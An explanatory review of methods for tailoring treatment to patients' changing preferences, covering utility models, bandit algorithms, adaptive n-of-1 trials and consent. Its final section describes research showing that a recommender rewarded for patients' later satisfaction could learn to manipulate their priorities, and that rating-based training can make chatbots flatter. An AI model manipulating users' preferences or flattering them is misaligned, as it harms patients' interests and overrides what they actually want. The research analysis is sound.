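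The paper also offers two cautious versions of the method. One recommends the treatment that is best under the largest share of plausible priorities. The other recommends the treatment whose worst result across those priorities is least bad. In the three-drug example, before the doctor asks the question, the first rule would recommend C and the second would recommend B.

### APP-RL

Zhong and Wang (2026), in *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)*, use two outcomes, efficacy F and toxicity S, and score both so that higher is better. Utility at each stage of treatment is

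U = Φ(H) × F + (1 − Φ(H)) × S

H is the patient's preference, which can be any number. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns H into a weight on efficacy between 0 and 1, so Φ(H) has the same role as w. If H is 0, both outcomes count equally, and if H is 0.52, efficacy gets a weight of 0.70.

At each stage, patients fill in a questionnaire, which had ten questions in the simulations. The software has to estimate both each patient's preference and what each question reveals, so it alternates between the two until the estimates settle. Some questions reveal far more than others. In one simulation, a patient with H = 1 would say yes to the seventh question 99% of the time, and a patient with H = −1 only 16%. For the sixth question, the figures were 64% and 56%, so the answer hardly helped to estimate the patient's preference.

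The software then combines each patient's outcomes into a utility and builds a decision tree, which divides patients by characteristics such as age and assigns a treatment to each group. It chooses the divisions that give the highest estimated average utility. It also corrects for which patients tend to get which drug, since doctors don't prescribe at random. Like latent utility Q-learning, it starts with the last stage and works backwards.

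With one decision between two treatments and 300 simulated patients, APP-RL found the right treatment for 87% of them, compared with 71% for an earlier method by Butler and colleagues. With 1,000 patients, the figures were 97% and 77%. With two decisions and three treatments each, APP-RL got both decisions right for 82% to 92% of 1,000 patients, whereas random guessing would be right for about 11%. It was most accurate when the true rule was a tree, as it was in the comparison with the earlier method.

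These percentages are less relevant to individual priorities than they appear. Zhong and Wang simulated outcomes in which the right treatment for a given type of patient was better by a set amount whatever her priorities. The first-stage tree also divides patients by their characteristics, not their answers, so two patients of the same age and health with opposite priorities could get the same drug. The simulations show that the method can find good rules for groups when patients weigh outcomes differently, but not that it gives patients with different priorities different treatments.

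Neither paper analyzes the preferences of real patients. BEST supplied the design of a simulation, not the answers in it.

### Preferences that are revealed and preferences that change

The two methods make different assumptions about the effect of experience. Latent utility Q-learning assumes that each patient's priorities stay the same throughout, and the software gradually infers them. Zitovsky and colleagues describe one simulation as having evolving preferences, but in their equations they draw each patient's priorities only once. Only the relation between a patient's priorities and her answers changes from stage to stage.

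This fits the view that patients discover preferences they already have. In the BEST simulation, patients get better at reporting these preferences. Under the simulation's ranking formula, a patient ranks the three outcomes correctly about 32% of the time before any treatment and 76% after the first. The software can learn this pattern and give the later ranking more weight.

The assumption works badly if priorities really change. Suppose a patient's answers imply w = 0.7 three times before treatment and 0.45 every time afterwards, and the software treats all her answers as equally reliable reports of one fixed number. After the first new answer its estimate is 0.64, which still favors drug A over B. After the second it is 0.60, where the two drugs tie. The estimate favors B only after the third new answer, and by then its calculated uncertainty may be lower than ever because it is based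 on six answers.

In APP-RL, H can differ at each stage. In the two-stage simulation, the second preference depends on how well the first treatment went, so patients who did well tend to give efficacy more weight next time. The software estimates H from the latest questionnaire alone, assuming that the latest answers outweigh earlier ones. It would respond at once to the first answer of 0.45, but it would respond just as quickly to a patient having a bad week, because it doesn't use earlier answers to steady the estimate. The software also adds up utilities across stages, which brings back the assumption of a shared scale whenever priorities change from one stage to the next.

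A model could assume that a patient's priorities drift a little each month, and so give older answers less weight without discarding them. This would require an estimate of how fast priorities usually drift, and few studies have followed patients closely enough to provide one.

Both methods leave out something else that matters for a patient trying her first antidepressant. The software is unsure of her priorities, but the simulated patient answers from priorities she already has, with some random error. A real patient who has never lost her libido may be wrong in a consistent direction, and more questions of the same kind would not correct that. (The assistive bandit, a model of helping someone who is still learning what she likes, drops this assumption.)

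### What economists learned from prescriptions

Economists have used patient records to study how people learn about drugs. In *Uncertainty and Learning in Pharmaceutical Demand*, Crawford and Shum (2005) analyzed 98,634 prescriptions for ulcer drugs given to 34,972 people in Rome between 1990 and 1992.

In their model, each drug has two values for each patient. One is its effect on how she feels, including side effects, and the other is its effect on her chance of recovery. Both are fixed but unknown. Each prescription gives her and her doctor a noisy signal of them, and they combine it with what they believed before:

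new estimate = (noise × old estimate + uncertainty × signal) / (noise + uncertainty)

Noise and uncertainty are both variances, which measure spread. Suppose a patient expects a tolerability of 0.40 with an uncertainty of 0.04, and her first month gives a reading of 0.10 with noise of 0.02. Her new estimate is (0.40 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.04) / (0.04 + 0.02), or 0.20. Her remaining uncertainty is about 0.013, a third of what it was.

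Crawford and Shum found that one prescription resolved more than two thirds of patients' initial uncertainty, which is roughly the pace at which this hypothetical patient learns. They also estimated that patients dislike risk, which gives a familiar drug an advantage over an untried one. This helps explain why patients on ranitidine, the most popular drug, got it again 94% of the time. Among patients who had eight prescriptions, 10.0% switched drugs after the first, 8.8% after the second and 3.1% after the third, which fits early experimenting. Switching later became more common again, perhaps because some patients had learned that their drug was not working well.

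In simulations with the estimated model, patients who could learn and switch drugs did about as well as if they had known from the start how each drug would affect them. This is encouraging for treatment by trial and error, but patients would learn more slowly with antidepressants, which take weeks to work, than with ulcer drugs, which can relieve symptoms within days. The result also depends on the assumption that doctors choose exactly what is best for their patients.

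This model uses a single value for how a patient feels, which combines the relief, the side effects and how much she minds them. It does not represent her priorities separately, so if nausea began to bother her more, the model would treat the change as new information about the drug.

### Telling tolerance from priorities

Prescription records have this problem because a decision to stop a drug depends on her tolerance and her priorities together. Suppose the patient stopped drug A because its utility for her had fallen to 0.59. Many combinations of priorities and tolerability give that number:

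| Priority on benefit (w) | A's tolerability | A's utility | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.630 | 0.666 |
| 0.60 | 0.275 | 0.59 | 0.640 | 0.628 |
| 0.475 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.653 | 0.581 |

All three patients stop A, but the first should take C and the other two should take B. Records from a million patients who stopped A would not show which row a particular patient belongs in.

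Her next choice is limited evidence of whether her preferences have changed. If she picks B, she may have come to care more about side effects, or she may fear that C will make her as ill as A did.

Economists have found ways to separate a drug's effectiveness from its side effects. Crawford and Shum used the length of treatment to estimate how well each drug cured people. Chan, Narasimhan and Xie (2013), in *Treatment Effectiveness and Side Effects*, describe a study of AIDS patients that measured effectiveness with immune cell counts and inferred side effects from patients' failure to keep to treatment. No such measure of effectiveness existed for the erectile dysfunction drugs in their own study, so they combined 13,619 prescriptions by 828 American doctors with the reasons given for switching drugs. The reasons let them estimate that doctors were especially unsure about the effectiveness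 of Levitra and the side effects of Cialis, both new at the time. They could have estimated only an overall opinion of each drug from prescriptions alone.

Any clinic could easily record patients' stated reasons for stopping treatment. But "side effects" as a reason fits every row of the table, because it distinguishes side effects from lack of benefit but not tolerance from priorities.

To separate her tolerance from her priorities, the software needs information that depends on only one of them. It can estimate her tolerance from questions about events, such as how often she vomited. To check her priorities, the doctor can ask her to choose between the same two hypothetical drugs before treatment and after she stops A. A different answer suggests that her priorities have changed or that she now understands the side effects better. The second explanation is hard to rule out, but this matters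 less for the next prescription because the doctor should use her new answer either way.

### Short histories and patients who stop answering

Even with better questions, most patients will supply little information. In the Rome data, 54% of patients had only one prescription and 17% had two. So a model relies heavily on what it has learned about other patients. That is sensible for a first guess, but it brings back the problem of assuming that patients have average priorities, especially for unusual patients.

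Patients who stop treatment are often missing from the data. Suppose 100 people start drug A, 60 who give relief a weight of w = 0.7 and 40 who give it w = 0.45. If 6 of the first group and 20 of the second stop and never return a questionnaire, 54 of the remaining 74 have the higher weight. Software trained on their answers would estimate that 73% of patients put relief first, when the true figure is 60%. It would probably also overestimate how tolerable A is, because the people who tolerated it worst dropped out.

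Zitovsky and colleagues note that their method still works, though less precisely, if researchers skip the preference questions at some stages. This differs from patients leaving because they are unhappy, since the missing answers are then related to the priorities the software is meant to estimate.

Prescription records can hide this loss. Crawford and Shum treat a patient as recovered when her prescriptions end, unless the last one fell within the final six months of the data. Someone who stopped taking a drug because it made her ill would count as recovered. A short phone call to each patient who does not collect her next prescription, asking whether she stopped and why, would catch many of these cases.

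## Choosing what to try next

A patient with chronic pain has taken drug A for a year. It works fairly well for her, with a utility of 0.65. Her doctor thinks drug B has a 30% chance of suiting her much better, with a utility of 0.85, and a 70% chance of suiting her worse, with a utility of 0.50. B's expected utility is 0.605, so if she had to choose one drug permanently, she should stay on A.

But suppose she will need treatment for another 24 months, can tell within two months whether B suits her, and can go back to A if it doesn't. Trying B then raises her average utility over the 24 months to 0.701, because a bad result would last only two months and a good one would last the full two years. Software that always recommended the drug with the highest expected utility would keep her on A, so she would never learn whether B suits her.

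### Slot machines and regret

Mathematicians study this trade-off with the multi-armed bandit, a model of repeated choice among options whose value you can learn only by trying them. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a nickname for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. If she settles on one too early, she may miss a better one, but if she keeps sampling them all, she wastes money on bad ones.

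Regret measures what a person loses by not knowing the best option from the start. In each round, it is the average payoff of the best option minus the average payoff of the option she chose, and total regret is the sum over all rounds. If drug A gives a patient a good week 60% of the time and drug B 80%, the total regret for ten weeks on A is 10 × 0.2, or two good weeks. Trials of decision aids use "regret" differently, to mean a feeling. A patient can lose many good weeks on A without feeling regret if she never learns that B would have been better.

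Nobody can avoid regret altogether, because people have to try worse options to learn that they are worse. With the best strategies, regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from 100 rounds to 1,000 adds about as much regret as going from 10 to 100.

### One step of Thompson sampling

The oldest strategy of this kind dates from 1933, when Thompson proposed giving each treatment with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best (Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson, 2026, *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*).

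Suppose a patient has had two good weeks and one bad week on A, and one good and one bad week on B. The software starts with uniform priors, which means that it treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely before any results come in. After these five weeks, its average estimate is 0.60 for A and 0.50 for B, but both estimates are very uncertain. The chance that A's true rate is higher is

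∫₀¹ 12x²(1 − x) × (3x² − 2x³) dx = 22/35, or about 0.63

The first part, 12x²(1 − x), is the probability density for A's rate being x, and the second is the chance that B's rate is below x. The software therefore picks A with probability 0.63 and B with probability 0.37, then updates the figures after the next week:

| Next week | New chance that A is better |
|---|---|
| Good week on A | 0.71 |
| Bad week on A | 0.50 |
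| Good week on B | 0.50 |
| Bad week on B | 0.76 |

The software still sometimes selects the less promising drug, but less often as the evidence against it grows. Developers can adjust how often this happens by raising each drug's selection probability to a power and rescaling the results. Squaring the probabilities, for example, would raise A's chance of selection from 63% to 74%.

Thompson's aim was ethical, to achieve "a considerable saving of individuals otherwise sacrificed to the inferior treatment". Berry (2025), in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, similarly describes the model trial as a bandit problem in which treating participants well matters as much as treating later patients well.

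### A machine that sees choices but not results

Thompson sampling requires data on how each week went. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) examines how a machine could help a person who is still learning what she likes when the machine cannot see her results. The paper uses proofs and simulations, with no human participants.

In each round, the person asks for an option based on her experience so far. The machine receives her request and picks an option, which may not be the one she asked for. She then experiences the result, but the machine does not observe it. A medical equivalent would be a patient who requests drugs through an app that chooses which one she gets but does not record how she feels.

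If the person already knows what she wants and only makes occasional mistakes, the machine can give her whatever she has requested most often. Suppose she knows that B is better and asks for it 70% of the time. B will likely soon be her most frequent request. A formula derived by Chan and colleagues limits the machine's total regret to about 2.4 good weeks, however long treatment lasts. Helping her is easier than solving an ordinary bandit problem, in which regret keeps growing.

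The same rule can leave a learner stuck with the worse option. Suppose she knows that A gives a good week 60% of the time but has never tried B, which would give one 80% of the time. She starts with B and has a bad week, which happens 20% of the time. B now looks worse to her than A, so she asks for A. Within a few weeks A is her most frequent request, and the machine supplies nothing else. She learns nothing more about B, so she keeps asking for A and has, on average, one fewer good week in every five.

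She might have made this mistake without the machine, but the machine does nothing to correct it. It treats her repeated requests as independent evidence that A is better, although they all result from one bad week. Chan and colleagues prove that a small change solves the problem, provided that she most often requests the option with the best results so far. The machine gives her every option again occasionally, but less and less often, and otherwise follows her most frequent request. Eventually she has enough experience of each option to ask for the right one. The proof guarantees this only in the limit and doesn't say how long it takes, so it may take longer than a patient has.

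### The easiest patient to help

A patient who chooses well alone can be harder to help than one who chooses poorly. Suppose a patient follows a crude rule and asks for the same drug after a good week and the other one after a bad week. With the success rates above, she would spend a third of her time on the worse drug, however many years she had been taking them.

However, her requests reveal every result. If she took A and asks for A again, the week was good, and if she asks for B, it was bad. The machine can keep a full record of her results and use it to apply the best available strategy. A patient who weighs all her past weeks might ask for A again after a bad week because A has usually worked. She makes better choices, but each one reveals less about the previous week.

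Chan and colleagues simulated this with four options and 50 rounds, in which each result was a success or a failure. The figures below are the average change in the number of successes when the machine helped:

| How the simulated person chose | Machine with the correct model of her learning | Machine that assumed she knew what she wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Stay after a success, switch after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
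| Best option so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Options that might plausibly be very good, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| A nearly optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The person with the crude rule gained most from the machine's help, which reduced her regret to 3.5 successes, close to the 3.2 of the best unaided strategy. The machine made the nearly optimal person's results slightly worse because its training was imperfect. It could have done better by copying that person's choices.

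A machine built on the assumption that a learner already knew what she wanted usually led to worse results than no help. Using the wrong model of how she learned could also do harm. But a machine trained to help someone who mostly picks the best option so far improved results for all four of the less skilled learners. This is mildly encouraging, because nobody knows exactly how a given patient learns.

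In another version, the machine starts each round by either picking an option itself or letting the person choose. The machine learned a pattern that Chan and colleagues call explore, observe, exploit. It first gave the person each option in turn so that she could form an opinion, then let her choose and observed her choices, and finally kept giving her the option she seemed to like best. When the researchers trained the machine on people who already knew their preferences, it skipped the exploration. TriMaster, the diabetes trial, followed a similar order by giving patients all three drugs before asking which they preferred.

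### What patients can add by answering questions

Assuming that results are hidden makes sense for an online shop. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users*, a theoretical paper from 2021, makes a similar assumption about recommendation systems, which have data on whether a user accepts an item but not on how much she enjoys it. A clinic can ask the patient each week whether the week was good. Her answer gives the software as much information as the crude rule does, and she doesn't have to switch drugs to convey it. It is still imperfect evidence about the drug, because a bad week can have other causes.

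Software in a clinic should also suggest treatments rather than impose them. In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2018), Pandya, Huang and colleagues tested suggestions on 52 people who played a game with six slot machines for 30 rounds. Alone, people averaged a regret (the points lost by not always choosing the best machine) of 23, the same as a standard algorithm. A second algorithm, which explored less as the game neared its end, did only one point better than the standard one when each played alone. But people who received the second algorithm's suggestions did about six points better than those who received the standard algorithm's. Players changed their choice after seeing a suggestion only about 4% of the time. The suggestions seem to have influenced later rounds, so a developer cannot judge advice by whether people accept it immediately.

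Software may also correct choices that aren't mistakes. Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, simulated a machine that corrected for a person's dislike of risk. When the riskier option was better, the correction raised the person's average return from 82.0 to 84.1, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the safer option was better, the correction lowered the return from 161.4 to 159.2. A patient's caution may also be a priority rather than a bias, and then the software shouldn't correct it.

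Preferences that change during treatment are harder to handle. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows a person's preferences to differ in every round, but assumes that she always knows them and that the machine's actions cannot affect them. The paper proves fundamental limits on what a machine can learn when its actions can affect preferences, as they would if a treatment changed a patient's priorities.

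### N-of-1 trials that adapt

An ordinary n-of-1 trial fixes the order of treatments in advance, while an adaptive one uses the results so far to choose the next treatment. Before starting an adaptive trial, researchers have to decide whether they want to treat the patient well during the trial or learn as much as possible.

In *Bayesian adaptive N-of-1 trials for estimating population and individual treatment effects*, Senarathne, Overstall and McGree (2019) compared these aims in simulations of 20 patients, who each received either a drug or placebo in each of six periods. A bandit design based on Thompson sampling gave patients their better treatment most often. An information-seeking design, which assigned the treatment that would teach the researchers most, was better at identifying the right treatment for each patient. Each design did better on its own aim than ordinary randomization.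 The two aims conflicted most for the eleventh patient, who benefited more from the drug than anyone else. The information-seeking design often assigned her placebo because the researchers could learn more from it.

The pattern was the same in simulations based on a real n-of-1 trial of methylphenidate for cancer fatigue. Only 24 of the 43 patients completed that trial, which is a reason to favor designs that treat patients well during the trial. *A Bayesian‐bandit adaptive design for N‐of‐1 clinical trials* (2021) found in another simulation that patients were likely to benefit from Thompson sampling, especially those who responded differently from the average.

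*Designing and evaluating an online reinforcement learning agent for physical exercise recommendations* (Meier, Ensari and Konigorski, 2023) describes a planned trial for people with pain from endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows outside it. Participants would follow a standard exercise schedule for two weeks and the software's daily suggestions for another two, so the software would make only 14 decisions. In simulations, it still reduced pain more than the standard schedule in six of seven scenarios, and in the seventh the choice of exercise made no difference. It did so mainly by dropping bad exercises rather than finding the best one. Avoiding bad exercises seems a realistic aim for so short a trial.

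### Stopping when the answer is clear

A patient who is doing badly on one treatment will want to stop the trial early. But if she and her doctor test the results after every period and stop at the first significant difference, they will often be wrong. In *Anytime-valid inference in N-of-1 trials*, Malenica, Guo and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 trials of two equally good treatments. An ordinary test should find a false difference in 5% of trials, but repeating it after every period raised that rate to 60% by the sixth period.

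A confidence sequence lets a patient look at her results whenever she likes and stop once an interval excludes zero. It is a series of intervals wide enough that, about 95% of the time, all of them contain the true difference between treatments. The intervals achieved this coverage in simulations, but when the treatments differed, it took about 32 periods on average to stop, while the chronic pain patients in PREEMPT had only four to eight.

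A patient choosing for herself may not need such strict protection against false positives. If two treatments are equally good, she loses little by wrongly believing that one is better, unless the one she picks costs more or could cause harm she hasn't yet experienced. A regulator who makes the same mistake could approve a useless drug for everyone. She can reasonably act on a 75% chance that B is better, as long as her record gives that probability and doesn't list B as the better treatment.

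### Stimulators and hearing aids

Some devices already learn from comparisons that patients make by feel. In *Optimization of Spinal Cord Stimulation Using Bayesian Preference Learning and Its Validation*, Zhao, Ahmadi and colleagues (2021) worked with five people whose spinal cord injuries had paralyzed their legs. Each had an implanted spinal cord stimulator with trillions of possible settings.

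Participants used one movement setting a day at home without knowing its details. In the evening, they said whether they preferred it to the previous one. The researchers asked for comparisons because scores tend to drift. Every month, software fitted a model to the answers and chose new settings that looked promising or for which its predictions were uncertain. In a typical set of nine movement settings, six were new and three had already worked well. The researchers kept those three for ethical reasons, so that nobody spent a whole month trying only new settings.

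The models correctly predicted 71.5% of comparisons held back from training and 65.6% in a separate test on new comparisons, where guessing would have been right half the time. Their preference scores also correlated with how well participants performed movement tasks. These results show that the software learned real information about each person, but not that it chose better settings than an experienced clinician would have.

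Hearing aids are easier to adjust because the listener hears the difference at once. In *Personalization of Hearing Aid Fitting Based on Adaptive Dynamic Range Optimization*, software learned ten people's preferred loudness in five frequency bands. On average, they preferred the personalized settings about ten times as often as the standard ones, and understood speech just as well with them. Few clinics work this way. *Preferred Strength of Noise Reduction for Normally Hearing and Hearing-Impaired Listeners* cites a survey of 251 audiologists, of whom 58% used the manufacturer's default to adjust noise reduction and 38% used their own expertise. The paper suggests that they avoid paired comparisons because these take too long.

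### Why drugs are harder to compare than settings

A person can compare dozens of device settings, but few patients will try more than a handful of drugs. The simulations by Chan and colleagues used fifty rounds. At six weeks per round, that would take nearly six years. With only three or four treatment periods, the choice of bandit strategy matters less than a good initial estimate based on other patients.

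As in any n-of-1 trial, the effects of one drug can carry over into the next period, and a patient may blame withdrawal symptoms on the new drug. *Designing Robust N-of-1 Studies for Precision Medicine* describes a simulator that includes carry-over, gradual onset and drifting symptoms. Researchers can use it to plan for some of these problems by choosing the length of each period before treatment starts.

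Delayed benefit is the most serious difference for antidepressants. Suppose drug A has a utility of 0.6 every week, while drug B has 0.4 for six weeks and 0.8 after that. Over 24 weeks, B averages 0.70 and is clearly better, but a bandit algorithm that learned from weekly reports would probably stop choosing it within a month. Meier and colleagues accept this limitation for exercise. Their software counts only the change in pain two hours after a session, so it misses benefits that build up over months. For an antidepressant, the software would have to assess side effects and relief on separate schedules.

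A patient's health also changes, so a result from two years ago should count for less than one from last month. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* compares testing stimulator settings to trying on glasses, but warns that patients' needs change over time.

### Being able to go back

Patients can return to some treatments after stopping them, but not to others. The National Academy of Medicine's *Expanding the Role of N-of-1 Trials in the Precision Medicine Era* limits n-of-1 trials to reversible treatments. Software that suggests what to try next should also take reversibility into account.

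For the patient with chronic pain, the right choice depends on how easily she can return to drug A and how long she will need treatment. In the third row below, every change of drug costs her a month of withdrawal symptoms, with a utility of 0.30:

| What she does | Average utility over 24 months | Average utility over 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Stays on A | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| Tries B and can return freely | 0.701 | 0.675 |
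| Tries B, with a bad month at each change | 0.674 | 0.566 |
| Switches to B and cannot return | 0.605 | 0.605 |

Option value is what she gains by keeping a choice open. Over 24 months, being able to return to A raises the average value of trying B from 0.605 to 0.701 a month, a gain of 0.096. Without that option, staying on A would be better for her. If A might not work again after a break, trying B is still worthwhile on average as long as the chance of losing A is below about 53% and changing drugs causes no withdrawal symptoms.

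The same reasoning favors trying a tablet before an operation, even when the operation has a slightly higher expected utility, because a patient can usually still have the operation if the tablet fails but can't undo an operation. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. A patient with arthritis who spends a year trying mild drugs may lose cartilage that no later treatment will restore. The software should therefore account for what a patient could lose under each plan, including changing nothing.

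### Who has to agree

The machine in the assistive bandit can overrule the person's request without her agreement, although she sees which option it chose. A clinic must not overrule a patient's request and start another treatment without her agreement. Before the patient in the example agrees to try B, she should know that it is likely to be worse than A for the next two months, how long the test will last, what would end it early and how she would return to A. The clinician also has to agree, because the clinician is responsible for checking that B is safe with the patient's other medicines and illnesses.

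Both can set limits in advance. Meier and colleagues use an initial assessment to decide which exercises are safe for each participant, and the software can choose only among those. If the software chooses a treatment suggestion partly at random, as in Thompson sampling, the patient should know. Senarathne and colleagues point out that a random choice can never have a higher expected utility than the best deliberate one, although randomization protects a trial from hidden influences on the results. In ordinary care, the software could instead propose the drug most worth trying and explain why.

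A step that would mainly benefit other people is research, and it also needs an ethics board's approval. For example, under the information-seeking design, the patient who benefited most from the drug received placebo. Zhao and colleagues had ethics board approval, their participants' informed consent, and permission from the US Food and Drug Administration to test the device.

The patient may still prefer to stay on A. If several earlier drugs made her ill, two more uncertain months could be harder on her than the calculation accounts for.

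## When the tool shifts the patient's preferences

Software that suggests which treatment to try next also affects the preferences the patient later reports. She learns only from the drugs she takes, and she reads the tool's descriptions of them. Some of the preferences the tool records may therefore result from its own advice.

### Wording, order and the first drug

The wording of a doctor's message can change which treatment people prefer. In *Effects of Patient Portal Message Framing on Treatment Preferences and Expectations* (2026), American adults imagined being 60 with a torn meniscus (a piece of cartilage in the knee). Guidelines for older patients mostly favor treatment without surgery. Everyone saw the same scan report, followed by one of three messages from a doctor. Of those who read a neutral message, 53.7% preferred an injection or surgery, compared with 73.8% of those whose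 message described the tear as damage (odds ratio 2.43, 95% confidence interval 1.17 to 5.06).

The size of that effect is doubtful. The 195 respondents were online workers with an average age of 34. Nearly all had a university degree, yet 93% said they at least sometimes needed help reading medical material, which suggests that some did not read the questions carefully.

The order of the options can matter too. Abhyankar, Volk and colleagues (2013) explain in *Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids* that people who face a difficult trade-off often take shortcuts, such as settling for the first option that seems good enough, and tend to ignore missing information. A tool that lists drug A first, or leaves out one of its side effects, can influence the choice without stating anything false. Defaults probably work in a similar way. If the screen already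 shows a weight of 0.7 on benefit, a patient with no firm opinion may leave it there, and the software will record the developers' number as her preference.

A tool that chooses which drug a patient tries first may also make the patient more likely to prefer that drug. In PISCES, the kidney cancer trial, more patients preferred the drug they took first than the one they took second, although the diabetes trial TriMaster found little sign of this.

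Encouragement to persist is harder to judge, because "give it another two weeks" is good advice about nausea that will fade but bad advice about a drug that will never suit the patient. The main outcome in the PETRUSHKA trial was whether patients stayed on their first drug, and a tool tuned to that outcome could send the message in both cases. Patients may also persuade themselves that they want a treatment, as the women studied by Jansen and colleagues seem to have done once chemotherapy was part of their plan. According to research reviewed in *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), making a choice changes people's preferences most often when those preferences were already weak or uncertain. Most people choosing their first antidepressant have weak or uncertain preferences.

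### A reward that changes with the advice

Computer scientists often model repeated decisions as a Markov decision process. In each round, the machine observes a state and takes an action, the state changes, and the machine receives a reward. The machine looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the most total reward. The standard model has one fixed reward function, so it assumes the person's preferences never change.

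Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process adds a cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how the person judges what happens to her:

| Part of the model | In the patient's treatment |
|---|---|
| State, s | The drug she is taking and her symptoms |
| Action, a | The drug the tool recommends and the messages it sends |
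| Cognitive state, θ | Her priorities, beliefs and mood |
| Transition function | How likely each new s and θ are, given the current ones and the action |
| Reward functions, R_θ | The score she would give a month of treatment, with one function for each θ |

The action can change the patient's preferences θ as well as the state s. The same month on the same drug can then score differently depending on whether it is judged by the patient's preferences before or after the change.

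Take drugs A and B from the earlier examples and add drug M, which is very mild and barely works:

| Drug | Benefit | Tolerability | Utility at w = 0.7 | Utility at w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.680 | 0.480 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.630 | 0.680 |
| M | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.495 | 0.820 |

The patient puts relief first (w = 0.7), so drug A is the tool's best option for her, at 0.68. But suppose a month of messages about the dangers of side effects, and about how few people ever feel fully well, would lower her w to 0.2. She would then rate drug M at 0.82, even though she would still be depressed. If the tool is rewarded for her later satisfaction, it gets a higher reward by lowering her expectations and recommending drug M than by relieving her depression with drug A.

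Software that tries many messages and repeats those followed by high ratings could learn to shift a patient's preferences without anyone programming it to. This is possible because the patient's changing preferences are part of the environment the software learns to predict.

### Four ways to judge the same six months

Suppose the tool can follow one of two plans for six months. It can recommend A and leave her priorities alone, or it can recommend M and send the messages, in which case w is 0.7 in the first month and 0.2 in the other five. Without the tool, she would take drug B and her priorities would stay the same. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such a system. Four of them give these totals:

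| Whose preferences judge the treatment | Drug A, no persuasion | Drug M, with persuasion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her initial ones | 4.08 | 2.97 | Drug A |
| Her current ones in each month | 4.08 | 4.60 | Drug M |
| Her final ones | 4.08 | 4.92 | Drug M |
| Every set she could come to hold | Worse than B at w = 0.2 | Worse than B at w = 0.7 | No change from B |

Judging each month by her preferences at the time rewards persuasion once the plan runs for three months or more, even though it seems fair because she is the one living through it. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, in a simple class of cases, a long enough plan will always include influence if the person can be better satisfied on average after it than without it. A shorter plan removes that incentive but can create others. A tool that looked only one day ahead might promise her that the nausea will soon pass,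 which would please her today but make her trust it less later.

Judging by her final preferences is worse, because it ignores her original wishes. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to the common practice of training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, which can teach a model to flatter. Researchers are looking for ways to reduce this flattery. Stanford University (2026) reports that telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" makes it more critical.

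Her initial preferences give the right answer here, but only because nothing except the tool would have changed them. If two months of side effects had lowered her w to 0.2, a tool that still used 0.7 would keep recommending A and would score higher by talking her out of stopping. This objective can even push people away from the preferences it is based on. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who wants to be a poet but will hate being one. An assistant that optimizes for his initial wish persuades him to become a poet and then keeps him from quitting.

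The last row is the objective that Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD. It allows a plan only if the plan is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could reach, and no other such plan beats it. Neither plan qualifies for this patient, so the tool should do nothing. This is very cautious, and also rather strange, because only the tool's messages would have given her the preferences that rule out drug A.

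Another of the eight lets the tool act only in ways that leave her preferences to develop as they would have without it. This would rule out the manipulative messages, but it could also rule out any trial of a new drug that she might learn from, because in this model both learning and persuasion change θ.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either permit unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. The mathematics cannot show which influence is unwanted, because with the same numbers, the messages that lowered w could have been good therapy for someone whose hopes of perfect health were making her miserable. Carroll and colleagues used deliberately tiny examples with no data from real people, and assumed that researchers know every set of preferences a person might hold. The examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in a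 clinic.

Kanwal and Tran, who build on this kind of model, want designers to control how a system changes people's preferences instead of trying to find the right preferences to satisfy. They think changes should rest on good information and have the person's endorsement on reflection, with limits that guard against manipulation. These criteria are sensible, but no experiment yet supports the framework. Someone would still have to decide whether a patient who now accepts partial relief has thought it over or been worn down.

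### Whose preferences count

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul illustrates choices like this with an imagined offer to become a vampire. *Vampire Problems in Pediatric Kidney Transplantation* explains her distinction between epistemically and personally transformative experiences. An epistemically transformative experience teaches a person something she could not have learned without it, and a personally transformative one changes her core preferences. Becoming a parent can be both. A person facing such a choice cannot estimate how much she will value the result, and she will care about different things once she has experienced it. Paul suggests that she can instead ask whether she wants to discover who she would become.

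Losing her libido might be epistemically transformative for the antidepressant patient, though it probably wouldn't change who she is. The problem is more serious for drugs such as psychedelics, and *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* argues that it goes beyond medicine's ordinary uncertainty. A patient who hears that 30 in 100 people get nausea does not know whether she will be one of them, but she can roughly judge how much she would mind. The percentage is little help if she cannot imagine the outcome at all.

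*Giving Consent to the Ineffable* replies that patients who suffer deeply know enough to consent, because they know they want to leave their present state and can understand what the treatment is for. This is a good answer for someone choosing between treatment and continued misery. It helps less with a choice between two drugs that both offer relief, which is the choice most decision tools support.

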